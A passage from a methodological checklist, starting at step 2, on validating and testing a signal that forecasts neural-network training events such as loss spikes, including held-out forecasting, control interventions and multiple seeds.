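2. Compare the signal's lead with that of ordinary early events, such as memorisation or the end of warm-up. Look for the signal in runs where the outcome never happens.
3. Forecast the outcome in runs that played no part in choosing the signal. Compare the errors with those of a simple rule, such as guessing the average time, and count the false alarms.
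4. Branch from several stages of training and several seeds, using more than one strength of intervention. Measure the signal again to confirm that it moved as intended.
5. Run a control that disturbs training by a similar amount but leaves the signal alone. Check how well the network fits its training data as well as the final outcome.
6. Change the signal in a second way. If the outcome is different, attribute the effect to the particular change rather than to the metric.

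The first three steps are enough to get a warning of loss spikes, but preventing them requires the fourth. If there is some other reason to think the signal matters, the fourth step is worth taking even when the signal forecasts poorly, because good regulation may be hiding the signal's effect.
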